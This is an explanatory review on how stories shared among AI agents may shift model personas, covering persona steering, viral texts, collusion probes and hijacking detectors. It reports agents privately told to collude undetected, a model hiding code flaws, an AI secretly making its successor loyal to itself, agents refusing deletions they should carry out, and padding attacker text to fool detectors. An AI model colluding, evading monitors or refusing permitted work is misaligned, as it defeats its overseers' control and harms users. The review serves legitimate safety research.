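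In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns from its training text to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that later training on dialogues refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished model behaves. On this view, text matters partly because it is evidence about which character is speaking.

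Some invented numbers show how little lore might be enough. Suppose that a model gives a 95 per cent chance that a museum agent is a plain cataloguer and 5 per cent that it is a solemn keeper. A keeper is 20 times as likely to write "we carry what the water left". After one such line, the chance of a keeper is

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.51

and after a second it is 95 per cent. Once the agent writes in that voice, its own lines add to the evidence. In practice, the training on dialogues probably makes the Assistant much harder to displace than this.

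The effect should also depend on whether the lines are the agent's own or other agents'. If seven other agents write like keepers, their posts are evidence about them and only indirectly about the eighth, whereas a line in the eighth agent's own SOUL.md describes that agent directly. If the account is right, the same legend should change an agent's persona more when it appears in the agent's SOUL.md than when it appears in a forum thread.

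Marks and colleagues support their account mainly with surprising results from training. A model trained to slip security flaws into code may also start to express a wish to harm people. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code without developing this wider hostility. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of person each case implies, since someone who hides flaws from a client is probably malicious, while someone who supplies them on request is only following instructions.

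In another example, which is closer to a shared story, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training had included no examples of such replies. But the model had learned the description in training, and an agent that reads a legend once may respond differently.

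### The character or the plot

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe several rival views. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it resembles a neutral simulator, and only the characters have goals. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to whichever one keeps a user talking.

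In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a text, written in a user's voice, in which a coin flip would decide which of two tasks to request. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The text broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its assistant training, the same model was typically close to an even split across many versions of this test. The Assistant's preferences thus affected a line that the Assistant was not speaking. Each of these views can explain that effect, which makes the question hard to settle.

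Another possibility is that the model is continuing a whole story in which the Assistant is one character, and the plot may take a bad turn that the character never intended. Marks and colleagues call this "narrative agency" and give the example of a helpful assistant that is slowly corrupted, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*. This possibility matters more for groups. An agent surrounded by stories of rebellion might rebel because that is how such stories continue, even if its traits have not changed.

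If the shared story has changed an agent's persona, its behaviour should also change in unrelated work, such as the museum agent's emails about opening hours. But if the agent is only continuing the plot, the effect should last only as long as its context still reads like part of the story.

### Finding a character in the numbers

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a persona there. For every piece of text it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), looked for directions in these numbers that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which starts from a plain description of a trait and compares two groups of answers:

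persona vector = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Imagine activations with only two numbers. Solemn answers average (3, 5) and plain answers (3, 1), so the difference is (0, 4), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. To measure how solemn a new answer is, one multiplies its activations by this vector, just as one multiplies two embeddings to compare them. An answer at (2, 4) gets

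2 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4

which is closer to the solemn average of 5 than to the plain average of 1. This value is the answer's projection on the vector.

A projection shows only that an answer resembles the solemn ones inside the model. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of the vector while the model is writing, which they call steering:

new activations = old activations + α × vector

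With α = −3, the answer at (2, 4) moves to (2, 1). If the model then writes more plainly, the direction influences its manner.

According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making things up, and adding a vector produced the corresponding behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples in the context all moved models along the same vectors. So text that a model only reads can shift some of the same internal quantities as training does. However, those examples displayed the trait openly, and a legend about lost catalogue entries would have to suggest a trait less directly.

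### The Assistant and its opposite

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this kind of comparison to 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and an egregore, a kind of group mind. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was among the strongest models at the time. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for every character. The researchers averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average over all characters from the model's average activations when responding normally. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It roughly matches the direction in which the characters differed most, with reviewers and consultants towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other.

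When the researchers steered the models away from the Assistant persona, the models began to misidentify themselves. When told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

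The far end of the axis is the average of the characters on the list, which Claude Sonnet 4 had helped to write. The list included oracles, leviathans and wraiths, so the result does not show that a mystical persona underlies every assistant. A list full of accountants and plumbers might have put a different persona at the opposite end from the assistant.

The axis does not seem to come from assistant training alone. Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had not yet been trained as assistants while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. This fits the view that developers select and refine a character the model could already produce.

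### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the Assistant's region without steering by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each kind and repeated the procedure with three different models as the user. All three target models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional troubles, as in therapy, or questioned the model about AI and its own awareness.

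Individual messages showed a similar pattern. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the Assistant persona. It moved away when users disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or demanded that it reflect on its own workings or describe what its existence is like. Much agent lore belongs to this second group. A myth about what remains of an agent after its context is gone prompts this kind of reflection, unlike a log entry about a faulty script. But nobody played another agent in these conversations, so whether lore from other agents has the same effect is untested.

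The drift may also be short-lived. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. In one conversation, they had Qwen play a broker of illegal stock tips, which moved it far from the Assistant. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it was back in its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. A few routine tasks might likewise undo the effect of a group's lore on an agent, unless the lore is in a file that the harness loads every time.

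Distance from the Assistant also predicts some harmful behaviour. The researchers had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request (correlation 0.39 to 0.52), but distance accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet models complied more often as the demon. A solemn keeper of salvaged things could therefore be far from the Assistant and still be harmless.

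### A floor under the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift by changing the activations directly. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for the projection on the axis:

new activations = old activations − v × min(projection − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3 × v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the value for typical Assistant answers and applied the method to several neighbouring layers (successive stages of the model's computation).

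The researchers tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would agree to harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, and their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence held up. With a reduction of that size, about a quarter to a third of attempts would still succeed. The researchers also used these tests to choose the best of many settings, so capping may help somewhat less on new prompts.

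Capping also changed longer conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had found a new theory of AI sentience and said their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged and did not encourage the belief.

For shared stories, capping is useful mainly as an experimental tool. If a story changes an agent's actions and capping removes the change, the story probably acted by moving the agent away from the Assistant persona.

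### A voice that recurs in spreading texts

Papadopoulos and colleagues optimised texts to spread from agent to agent, and the results were similar in style whether they promoted whales or AI supremacy. The texts referred to echoes and frequencies, used the word "nodes" for agents, and included warnings about what would be lost when a context was cleared. The researchers wanted to know whether such themes had survived because they helped the texts spread, or because Kimi K2.5, the model that drafted the texts, tended to write that way.

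They therefore had Kimi write ten new texts for each belief or action, without selecting for success. They then repeated this with a more neutral request that left out hints such as the mention of contexts being cleared. Claude checked all the texts for six themes.

| Theme | New texts, neutral request | New texts, original request | Optimised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes, mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
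| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and continuity | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Imitation technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Nodes that must align | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

A theme that helped texts survive should be more common among the optimised ones. But most themes were about as common in texts that had never competed, and convergence was much rarer after optimisation. So the texts' manner comes largely from the model prior. The request also contributed, since talk of consciousness and continuity fell from 96 to 53 per cent when its hints were removed. Other models' texts had similar themes, with Llama 3.3 as the main exception.

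The themes may still help the texts spread a little better. When the researchers had a model rewrite the texts without the themes, the harmful texts in particular spread less well on average. But the themes are not necessary, since some texts optimised from scratch without them spread well.

### What the voice looks like inside a model

Papadopoulos and colleagues then looked for this manner in the activations of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B. They paired each themed text with a plain version that promoted the same belief and also aimed to spread it. They then subtracted the average activations for the plain versions from those for the themed texts to get a "viral vector".

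They compared this vector with the character vectors from *The Assistant Axis* and with similar vectors for emotions. In both models, the closest characters included oracle, eldritch and echo, and the closest emotions included melancholy and contemplative. The least similar characters included student in both models and assistant in Qwen. This agrees with the mystical prose that Lu and colleagues got by steering away from the Assistant. The evidence is not fully independent, because both papers use the same list of characters and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote both.

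In the final experiment, the researchers gave each model a passion, such as a love of books, and a single tool for messaging other agents. They asked it "What do you want to do?" and counted how often it used the tool. Without steering, Gemma might draft a list of recommended books. When steered with the viral vector, it wrote to another agent to recommend a novel. Both models sent messages substantially more often as the steering got stronger, until Gemma's output stopped making sense.

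This is the closest any of this work comes to showing how a story's style could affect an agent's actions. But the researchers point out a confound. If the themed texts also urged agents more strongly to spread the message, the vector would reflect that urging too, and steering with it would lead to more messages even if the themes of echoes and nodes had no effect. The agent also had only one tool, so steering that made it more likely to use any tool would produce the same result. Giving it a second tool, such as one for saving notes, would separate a tendency to share from a general tendency to act.

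### Personas that people carry between chats

A similar voice had already appeared in conversations between people and chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) reviewed hundreds of online accounts by hand and described "Spiral Personas". These chatbot characters were preoccupied with spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and they encouraged users to create more of them. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce such a persona, and "spores", longer files meant to restore a particular one. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, they worked about half the time.

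A seed is a small-scale version of the proposed mechanism, because a text written with one model makes another model more likely to produce a certain character. Lopez's other observations fit a common cause better than contagion. Almost all the cases could be traced to ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o, and they surged in early April 2025, shortly after an update to that model. Some users were upset to find that others had published the insights they reached with their own chatbots, which suggests the model had offered the same ideas to many people separately.

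People also did the copying. Lopez calls the personas parasitic when they harm their users, for example by reinforcing false beliefs. A reader objects in the comments that someone who believes a sentient being needs help would naturally post its messages, so the spread may depend more on the users' beliefs than on any special quality of the text. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One possible test is whether the spiral themes are equally common among users who never saw a seed, in which case the seeds would explain little about why the themes appear.

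Lopez was looking for cases that fit the pattern, and the survey includes no count of ordinary conversations for comparison. The survey is therefore better evidence that this persona exists than that it spreads.

### When the lore becomes training data

Many of the manifestos Lopez collected were explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. If that worked, a story could change the personas of agents that never read it in their context.

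*The Moltbook Files* tested how training on agent-written posts affects a model in general. The researchers further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and measured how often it picked the true answer to questions that invite common misconceptions. The rate fell from 0.366 to 0.187 with the heaviest of three training settings. This drop is consistent with the agents' posts having corrupted the model, but does not by itself show that they did.

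But the same number of Reddit posts lowered the rate to 0.214. With the lightest setting, Reddit posts lowered it slightly more than Moltbook posts did, to 0.209 compared with 0.231. Scores for how well the model's answers reflected human values also fell in both cases, and were lowest with the middle setting. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training an assistant on forum posts, whoever wrote them. The tests did not look for Moltbook's own themes, so they cannot show whether the model picked up any of its lore.

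Stories written to make a point can have a much larger effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the texts about AI. They then asked each model to choose between two actions an AI assistant might take. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the AI's developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. For about two thirds of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. They generated none for the rest.

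| Texts about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| As found, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| As found, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text. Stories about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices almost as much on questions the stories didn't cover as on questions they did. This suggests that the model had learned something general about how an AI acts, as the persona account would predict. However, all the questions offered a choice between two described actions, so the model may have learned to recognise the answer that sounds responsible. The models were too weak to test in real tasks with tools.

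Stories about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. After all the models had gone through the same assistant training, the one trained on the bad stories made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Marks and colleagues cite this work as showing that bad stories lead to a worse assistant, but that holds only for some versions of the experiment, in which the researchers added the stories near the end of the initial training. Good stories kept most of their effect after assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the harmful action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

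Adding the good documents only during the last 1 per cent of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout. Even this smaller amount was about 500 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the posts in *The Moltbook Files* contain about 23 million. Only a small part of those posts is lore, and the lore does not repeat one lesson thousands of times. To change a later model's persona in this way, a group's legend would probably need far more copies, or a developer who chose to include it.

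### From a group's story to an action

None of these studies tests whether a story that a group made itself changes a model's activations and, through them, its actions. Lu and colleagues measured activations and answers, but simulated users supplied the conversations. Papadopoulos and colleagues linked a writing style to sending messages, but they had a model write and optimise the texts. Tice and colleagues used documents written for the experiment and measured hypothetical choices.

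Such a study is possible with any open-weight model that can use tools. The museum agents would first have to develop their flood legend without help. The researchers would then give new agents either the legend or an incident report with the same facts and the same advice about deletions, and record the new agents' activations and decisions. Matching the advice would avoid the confound in the viral vector.

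Suppose that agents with the legend refuse a deletion in 80 per cent of runs, and agents with the report refuse in 60 per cent. The researchers then repeat both conditions with activation capping. If the rates are now 65 and 60 per cent, most of the legend's effect seems to depend on moving the agent away from the Assistant. If the gap is still 20 points, the effect may come from the plot, from what the agent learns about deletions, or from a change in a trait that the Assistant Axis does not measure. To check for such a trait, the researchers could compare the two groups' activations while the agents answer emails about opening hours, which mention neither the flood nor deletions.

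## How drift can be detected and traced to its cause

If the museum agent that acts as a solemn keeper of salvaged things starts refusing every deletion, staff have to notice the change and then find out whether the flood legend caused it. A detector can help them notice the change, but even a perfect one may not show the cause. To trace the change to the legend, they need an experiment that exposes some agents to the legend and not others.

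### Changed compared with what

An owner's description of an agent is a poor starting point for measuring drift, because the agent may not match it to begin with. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people values taken from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had them argue in pairs about topics such as the retirement age. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or a small Gemma model, and kept a summary of each conversation. About half did not express their assigned values at the start, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted later. Someone who looked only at the last conversations would have attributed the mismatch to contact between the agents, although most of it existed beforehand.

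The better comparison is with the same agent's earlier behaviour. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating long dialogues, puts the same questions to an agent before a conversation and at set turns during it, then measures how far the embeddings of the answers have moved. A model rarely words an answer the same way twice, so one should also ask each question several times before any contact to see how much the answers vary by chance.

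### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | New words, topics or opinions | A change the agent never mentions |
| Memory files | What the agent will read again once its context is gone | Influence that lasts only as long as the context |
| Answers to probe questions | Changed views on matters its work does not bring up | A change that appears only in the middle of a task |
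| Actions | Changes that have consequences | A tendency the agent has had no occasion to act on |
| Activations | A change that appears in no output | What the change means, or what caused it |

Researchers have tested detectors mainly on two problems related to drift, collusion and hijacking. In collusion, agents work together towards an outcome their operator has not approved, and in hijacking, text planted by an attacker redirects an agent. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

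Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of the committees, some agents were privately instructed to steer the group towards the worse option without being noticed. In 57 per cent of these attempts, none of the instructed agents publicly argued for that option before the vote. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, cite an environment in which agents came to collude without any instruction and put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Public text can still be the best evidence. In another set of episodes, where agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, while their activation detector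 scored 0.50.

Memory files are useful evidence because an agent writes them for its own later use. Papadopoulos and colleagues used them to measure whether agents had adopted a belief, because judging the whole record or questioning agents afterwards gave noisy results. But a file shows only that the agent saved something, which it may never act on. A preference like the one that spread through talk of the number 613 would also leave nothing recognisable in the file.

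Probe questions can test for such a preference directly. *ContextEcho* (2026) interrupts long coding sessions with 25 fixed questions, each introduced by a request to set the coding task aside. Another model, which is not told when in the session each answer was given, scores the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sound like an ordinary assistant. In 22 of the 23 models tested, five questions about the model's coding work revealed larger changes than the full set did. Questions close to an agent's work may therefore be more sensitive to drift. The interruption could hide some drift, since Lu and colleagues found that a model's persona depends more on the latest message than on its earlier persona. Each question also stays in the agent's context, so it is safer to question a copy of the agent.

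Actions are the most direct evidence of a change that matters, but they may come late. In Mohsin and Rahman's test, a rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. Counts of actions can also fail to distinguish between different kinds of change. *Agent Drift* (2026) combines measures such as how often agents agree, how many messages they need to hand over a task and how much their outputs vary in length into an index. The index falls when agents agree less, whether because they have adopted a new creed or because they have started to check one another's work more carefully.

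Detectors may also rely on features that have little to do with an agent's aims. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that used the names of the agent's tools and simple features such as the length of the text those tools returned. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, the detector caught 3 per cent of attacks, down from 77 per cent.

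### Detectors that recognise an instruction

Activations looked like the most promising evidence. Rose and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on committees like those above. They then applied the probes to a blackjack game in which two agents passed each other hidden signals. The best method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed.

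All the colluders in the training data had received an instruction to collude, and none of the honest agents had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To check this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction together with a note that they had declined it. A probe trained by the earlier method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, trained with refusers among the harmless examples, separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' contexts and scored the same public messages again.

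They then trained another probe on agents that all had the same instruction and were free to join or refuse. Because the agents had all read the same text, this probe had to find something connected with the decision. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, but it worked less well as an alarm.

| Detector, used before the vote | Collusion attempts caught at 1 per cent false alarms |
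|---|---|
| Record of which option each agent argued for | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B, given the discussion | 10% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Mistral Small, given the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the harmless examples | 86% |

Three other detectors that used agents' messages caught more than the one in the first row, so the wording must contain clues besides the option an agent argues for. Mohsin and Rahman are therefore wrong to treat the first row as an upper bound on what anyone could learn from the public discussion.

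A detector for shared narratives could go wrong in the same way. If the museum's staff train a probe on agents with and without the flood legend in their contexts, it may learn to recognise the legend. It would then flag an agent that has read the story and thinks it silly. The staff would need to include such sceptical agents among their harmless examples. They should also retest the probe with the legend removed from the contexts.

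Probes may be more useful for a narrative that a model has learned in training, since no file would contain it. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' parameters and gave them no instruction. The probe from the last row distinguished these agents almost perfectly from agents trained on honest replies (AUROC 0.995). But at its old alarm threshold, it also flagged 21 per cent of the committees with honestly trained agents, so staff would have to reset the threshold for the new setting.

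### Twenty affected agents in a thousand

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when drift is rare. Take a population of 1,000 agents in which a legend has changed the behaviour of 20. A detector catches 80 per cent of affected agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

true alarms = 0.80 × 20 = 16

false alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 16 of the 65 flagged agents, about one in four, are affected. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unaffected agents, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and more than half of the flagged agents would be affected.

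Published tests tend to hide this problem. In the eleven evaluations of hijacking detectors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, the test sets that mixed both kinds of case contained 16 to 86 per cent attacks or anomalies. They tested a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 and calculated that, if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. The result also depended on which harmless sessions they included. The share of alarms that were true was 11.7 per cent when the harmless sessions were ordinary ones and 3.9 per cent when they were chosen to resemble attacks. In the museum, a session in which an agent writes a history of the flood because a visitor asked for one would be harmless but resemble an attack.

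None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than guessing on another. A monitor that needed no such training did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the second benchmark. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. At an attack rate of 2 per cent, about 10 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be true with Llama 3.3 as the language model, and 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

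Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If each weekly check wrongly flags 5 per cent of unaffected agents at random, about 40 per cent of those agents will have been flagged at least once after ten weeks. *Agent Drift* raises an alarm only when its index stays low for three windows in a row, each covering 50 interactions. This filters out brief dips, but the windows are rolling and may share many interactions, so they are not three independent checks.

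It can be easier to tell that a population has changed than to tell which agents have. If no agent were affected, the detector in the example would flag about 50 of the 1,000. It flagged 65, so one can estimate the affected share as

(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

which is correct, although most of the individual alarms are false. The estimate is fragile, however. If the detector's real false-alarm rate in this population were 6.5 per cent, it would flag 65 agents without any drift at all.

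### Four versions of the museum

Rose and colleagues first counted an agent as colluding only if it would have acted differently without some message from another agent. They then dropped this causal condition because checking it means running the same situation again without the message, which is possible with simulated museums but not in every setting.

Every museum in the experiment runs on the same model, has the same system prompt and loses the same four hundred entries. The researchers then set up four conditions.

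- **No contact.** Each agent works alone and never sees another agent's text.
- **Contact without the narrative.** The agents share a log, but a program replaces every telling of the legend with a plain account that contains the same facts and advice.
- **Contact with the group's own narrative.** The program only rewords the legend, so that these agents also read text that a program has edited.
- **Contact with another group's narrative.** The program replaces the legend with one that a different museum invented about the same accident.

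Afterwards, every agent gets the same requests to delete entries and the same unrelated emails to answer.

| Comparison | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Stories written with no contact and in groups with their own narrative | The group itself produced the narrative |
| A group's own narrative before and after its contexts are cleared | The narrative survives |
| Contact with the group's own narrative and contact without it | The narrative changes what agents write and do |
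| No contact and contact with the group's own narrative | The cause is something shared through contact, and not the common model, prompt or accident |
| No contact and contact without the narrative | How much of that change comes from contact alone |
| The group's own narrative and another group's | Whether the effect depends on what the story contains |

Suppose agents refuse 55 per cent of deletions with no contact, 60 per cent with contact but no legend, and 75 per cent with their own legend. Contact then accounts for 5 points and the legend for another 15. Suppose also that agents refuse only 48 per cent after reading another museum's legend, which praises an agent that quickly cleared away damaged entries. Refusals then change in the direction each story favours, which a general effect of dramatic writing would not explain. If both legends had led to 75 per cent, any tale of disaster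 might have had the same effect.

If the museums all invent nearly the same legend, the last comparison in the table will show little. The researchers could also add isolated agents that each receive the legend as a text and learn nothing about other readers, to separate the effect of reading the legend from the effect of knowing that everyone else has read it.

### Why the whole museum must be repeated

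Like the agents that shared a simulated town, eighty agents in one museum do not provide eighty independent results. A standard correction for this is

effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where N is the total number of agents, n is the number in each group and r is how strongly results within a group resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, eighty agents in ten museums of eight count as about 18 independent agents. Put all eighty in one museum and they count as about two.

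Identical populations can also develop differently. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that in the naming game, some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned a name they had agreed on for another. With only one museum in each condition, a difference between the conditions could be due to this kind of chance variation.

Testing whether the legend affects behaviour requires several museums in each condition. If it has no effect, there is still a 1 in 2 chance that a single museum with the legend refuses more deletions than a single museum without it. The chance that every museum with the legend refuses more deletions than every museum without it is 1 in 20 with three museums in each condition, and 1 in 252 with five. Adding agents to a single museum does not lower these chances.

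### Agents that recognise the experiment

A well-designed comparison can still mislead if the agents act out what they take the researchers to expect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines this problem in simulations of human societies. It sets out six conditions, whose initials form the name:

- **Profile:** the agents have different backgrounds.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another and not to a summary written by the researchers.
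- **Memory:** what they learn carries over from one round to the next.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions do not push them towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** they cannot tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data on real people, not only with a theory.

The audit covered 576 studies from 350 papers published up to May 2026. At least 91 per cent of the studies broke one or more of the six principles, and only 14 studies met them all. Most met the first three. Among studies that reported enough detail to judge, 47 per cent met minimal control, 38 per cent met unawareness and 36 per cent met realism.

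To test whether agents would be unaware of a study's purpose, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the purpose. The models succeeded in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent in a pilot with older models, and the paper concludes that the problem grows as models improve. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference may partly reflect which studies were included. The models also judged that 51 per cent of the instructions steered agents towards the result, though they agreed only moderately with human judges on this question.

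The researchers then repeated five experiments in a form that met the principles.

| Experiment | Original design | Design that met the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that believe a false news story | 56% | 33% |
| Friendships and enmities that form a "balanced" pattern | 61% | 34% |
| Retelling a message along a chain | Meaning kept fairly well | Meaning lost faster |
| Changing an answer to follow the majority | Common | Less common, and absent in some versions |
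| Growth of a friendship network | A few agents have very many friends | Same pattern |

Some of the original results clearly came from the instructions. The false-news prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their beliefs, and the retelling prompt told them to be as accurate as possible. Other results are harder to interpret. In the original majority experiment, the prompt stated how many agents gave each answer, while in the new version an agent had to infer this from a discussion. This disguised the experiment but also gave the agent less information about the majority. Agents might follow a majority readily whenever they can see one, as on a site that displays votes.

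*The PIMMUR Principles* also restricts its principles to claims about human society, so they do not cover studies of how a group of AI agents behaves as such. The museum's agents need no human backgrounds or comparison with human curators. Minimal control and unawareness still matter, since an agent that refuses a deletion because it has guessed the hypothesis might not refuse one at work.

Artificial experiments can still show what is possible. Barrie and Törnberg argued that models may reproduce published results. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied similarly that they wanted to know what groups of models do in an established setting, not whether conventions arise under all conditions. If a legend changes agents' deletions in one carefully controlled museum, then legends can have this effect, even if they rarely do elsewhere.

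Barrie and Törnberg point out that people have the same problem. Economics students, for example, are more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. Agents at work have also learned from texts about experiments and invented religions. If such knowledge leads a working agent to delete entries because of a legend, the entries are still lost. The knowledge misleads researchers only when it affects agents differently in the experiment than at work.

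The museum's researchers could check for this by showing the instructions and log to separate copies of the model and asking them what the experiment is about. They could then disguise the test, for example by mixing the deletion requests with routine work, until the copies guess wrong. With the test disguised, they could see whether the legend still changes how often agents refuse.

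## How a population's narratives can be steered

Suppose tests show that the flood legend leads the museum's agents to refuse deletions they should carry out. The staff could give every agent the same cooperative story, or cap the agents' activations, as in the experiments described earlier. They could also change who speaks, what the agents know and can edit, what the software allows, or which written rules the group follows.

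| What staff change | Example in the museum | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Add agents that always tell a plainer version of the flood | One-letter names and opinions about a tax |
| What agents know | Warn them about texts that ask readers to pass them on | Planted requests, optimised to spread |
| What agents can edit | Lock the file that holds their standing instructions | No direct comparison |
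| What the software allows | Block deletions that lack a recorded approval | No direct comparison |
| Which rules the group follows | Give all agents one constitution | Rules for a simple game |

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the original name, law or belief, and they tested the protective conditions in the second row only on planted texts. So there is no direct evidence of how well any of these measures would work against a story that agents invented themselves.

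### How many dissenters it takes

A group may keep its convention when a few members always use a different one, but abandon it when enough members do. Researchers call the share needed the critical mass. In theoretical models it is between 10 and 40 per cent of the group, and in an experiment with people it was about 25 per cent.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues tested whether some agents could overturn a convention shared by a whole group of language models. They started each group in complete agreement on the letter Q or M by filling every agent's memory with successful uses of that letter. They then had some agents always play the other letter, whatever their partners did. They counted a group as flipped once 95 per cent of its recent interactions were matches.

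| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

These groups tended to choose the letter M when they started without a convention. Replacing Q with M was usually easier than the reverse, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without any committed agents. In Llama 2 groups, Q replaced M only when two thirds of the agents, a majority, were committed to Q.

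If stories behave similarly, the museum's staff could easily promote a legend that the model already favours but would struggle to keep a dry incident report in circulation. A few agents might also be enough to bring the favoured legend back.

The agents' short memories probably helped the committed minorities. When 5 of 24 agents are committed, an ordinary agent meets one in 5 of every 23 interactions, or about 22 per cent. While the other agents still use the old letter, the chance that at least two of its last five partners were committed is

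1 − 0.78⁵ − 5 × 0.22 × 0.78⁴ ≈ 0.30

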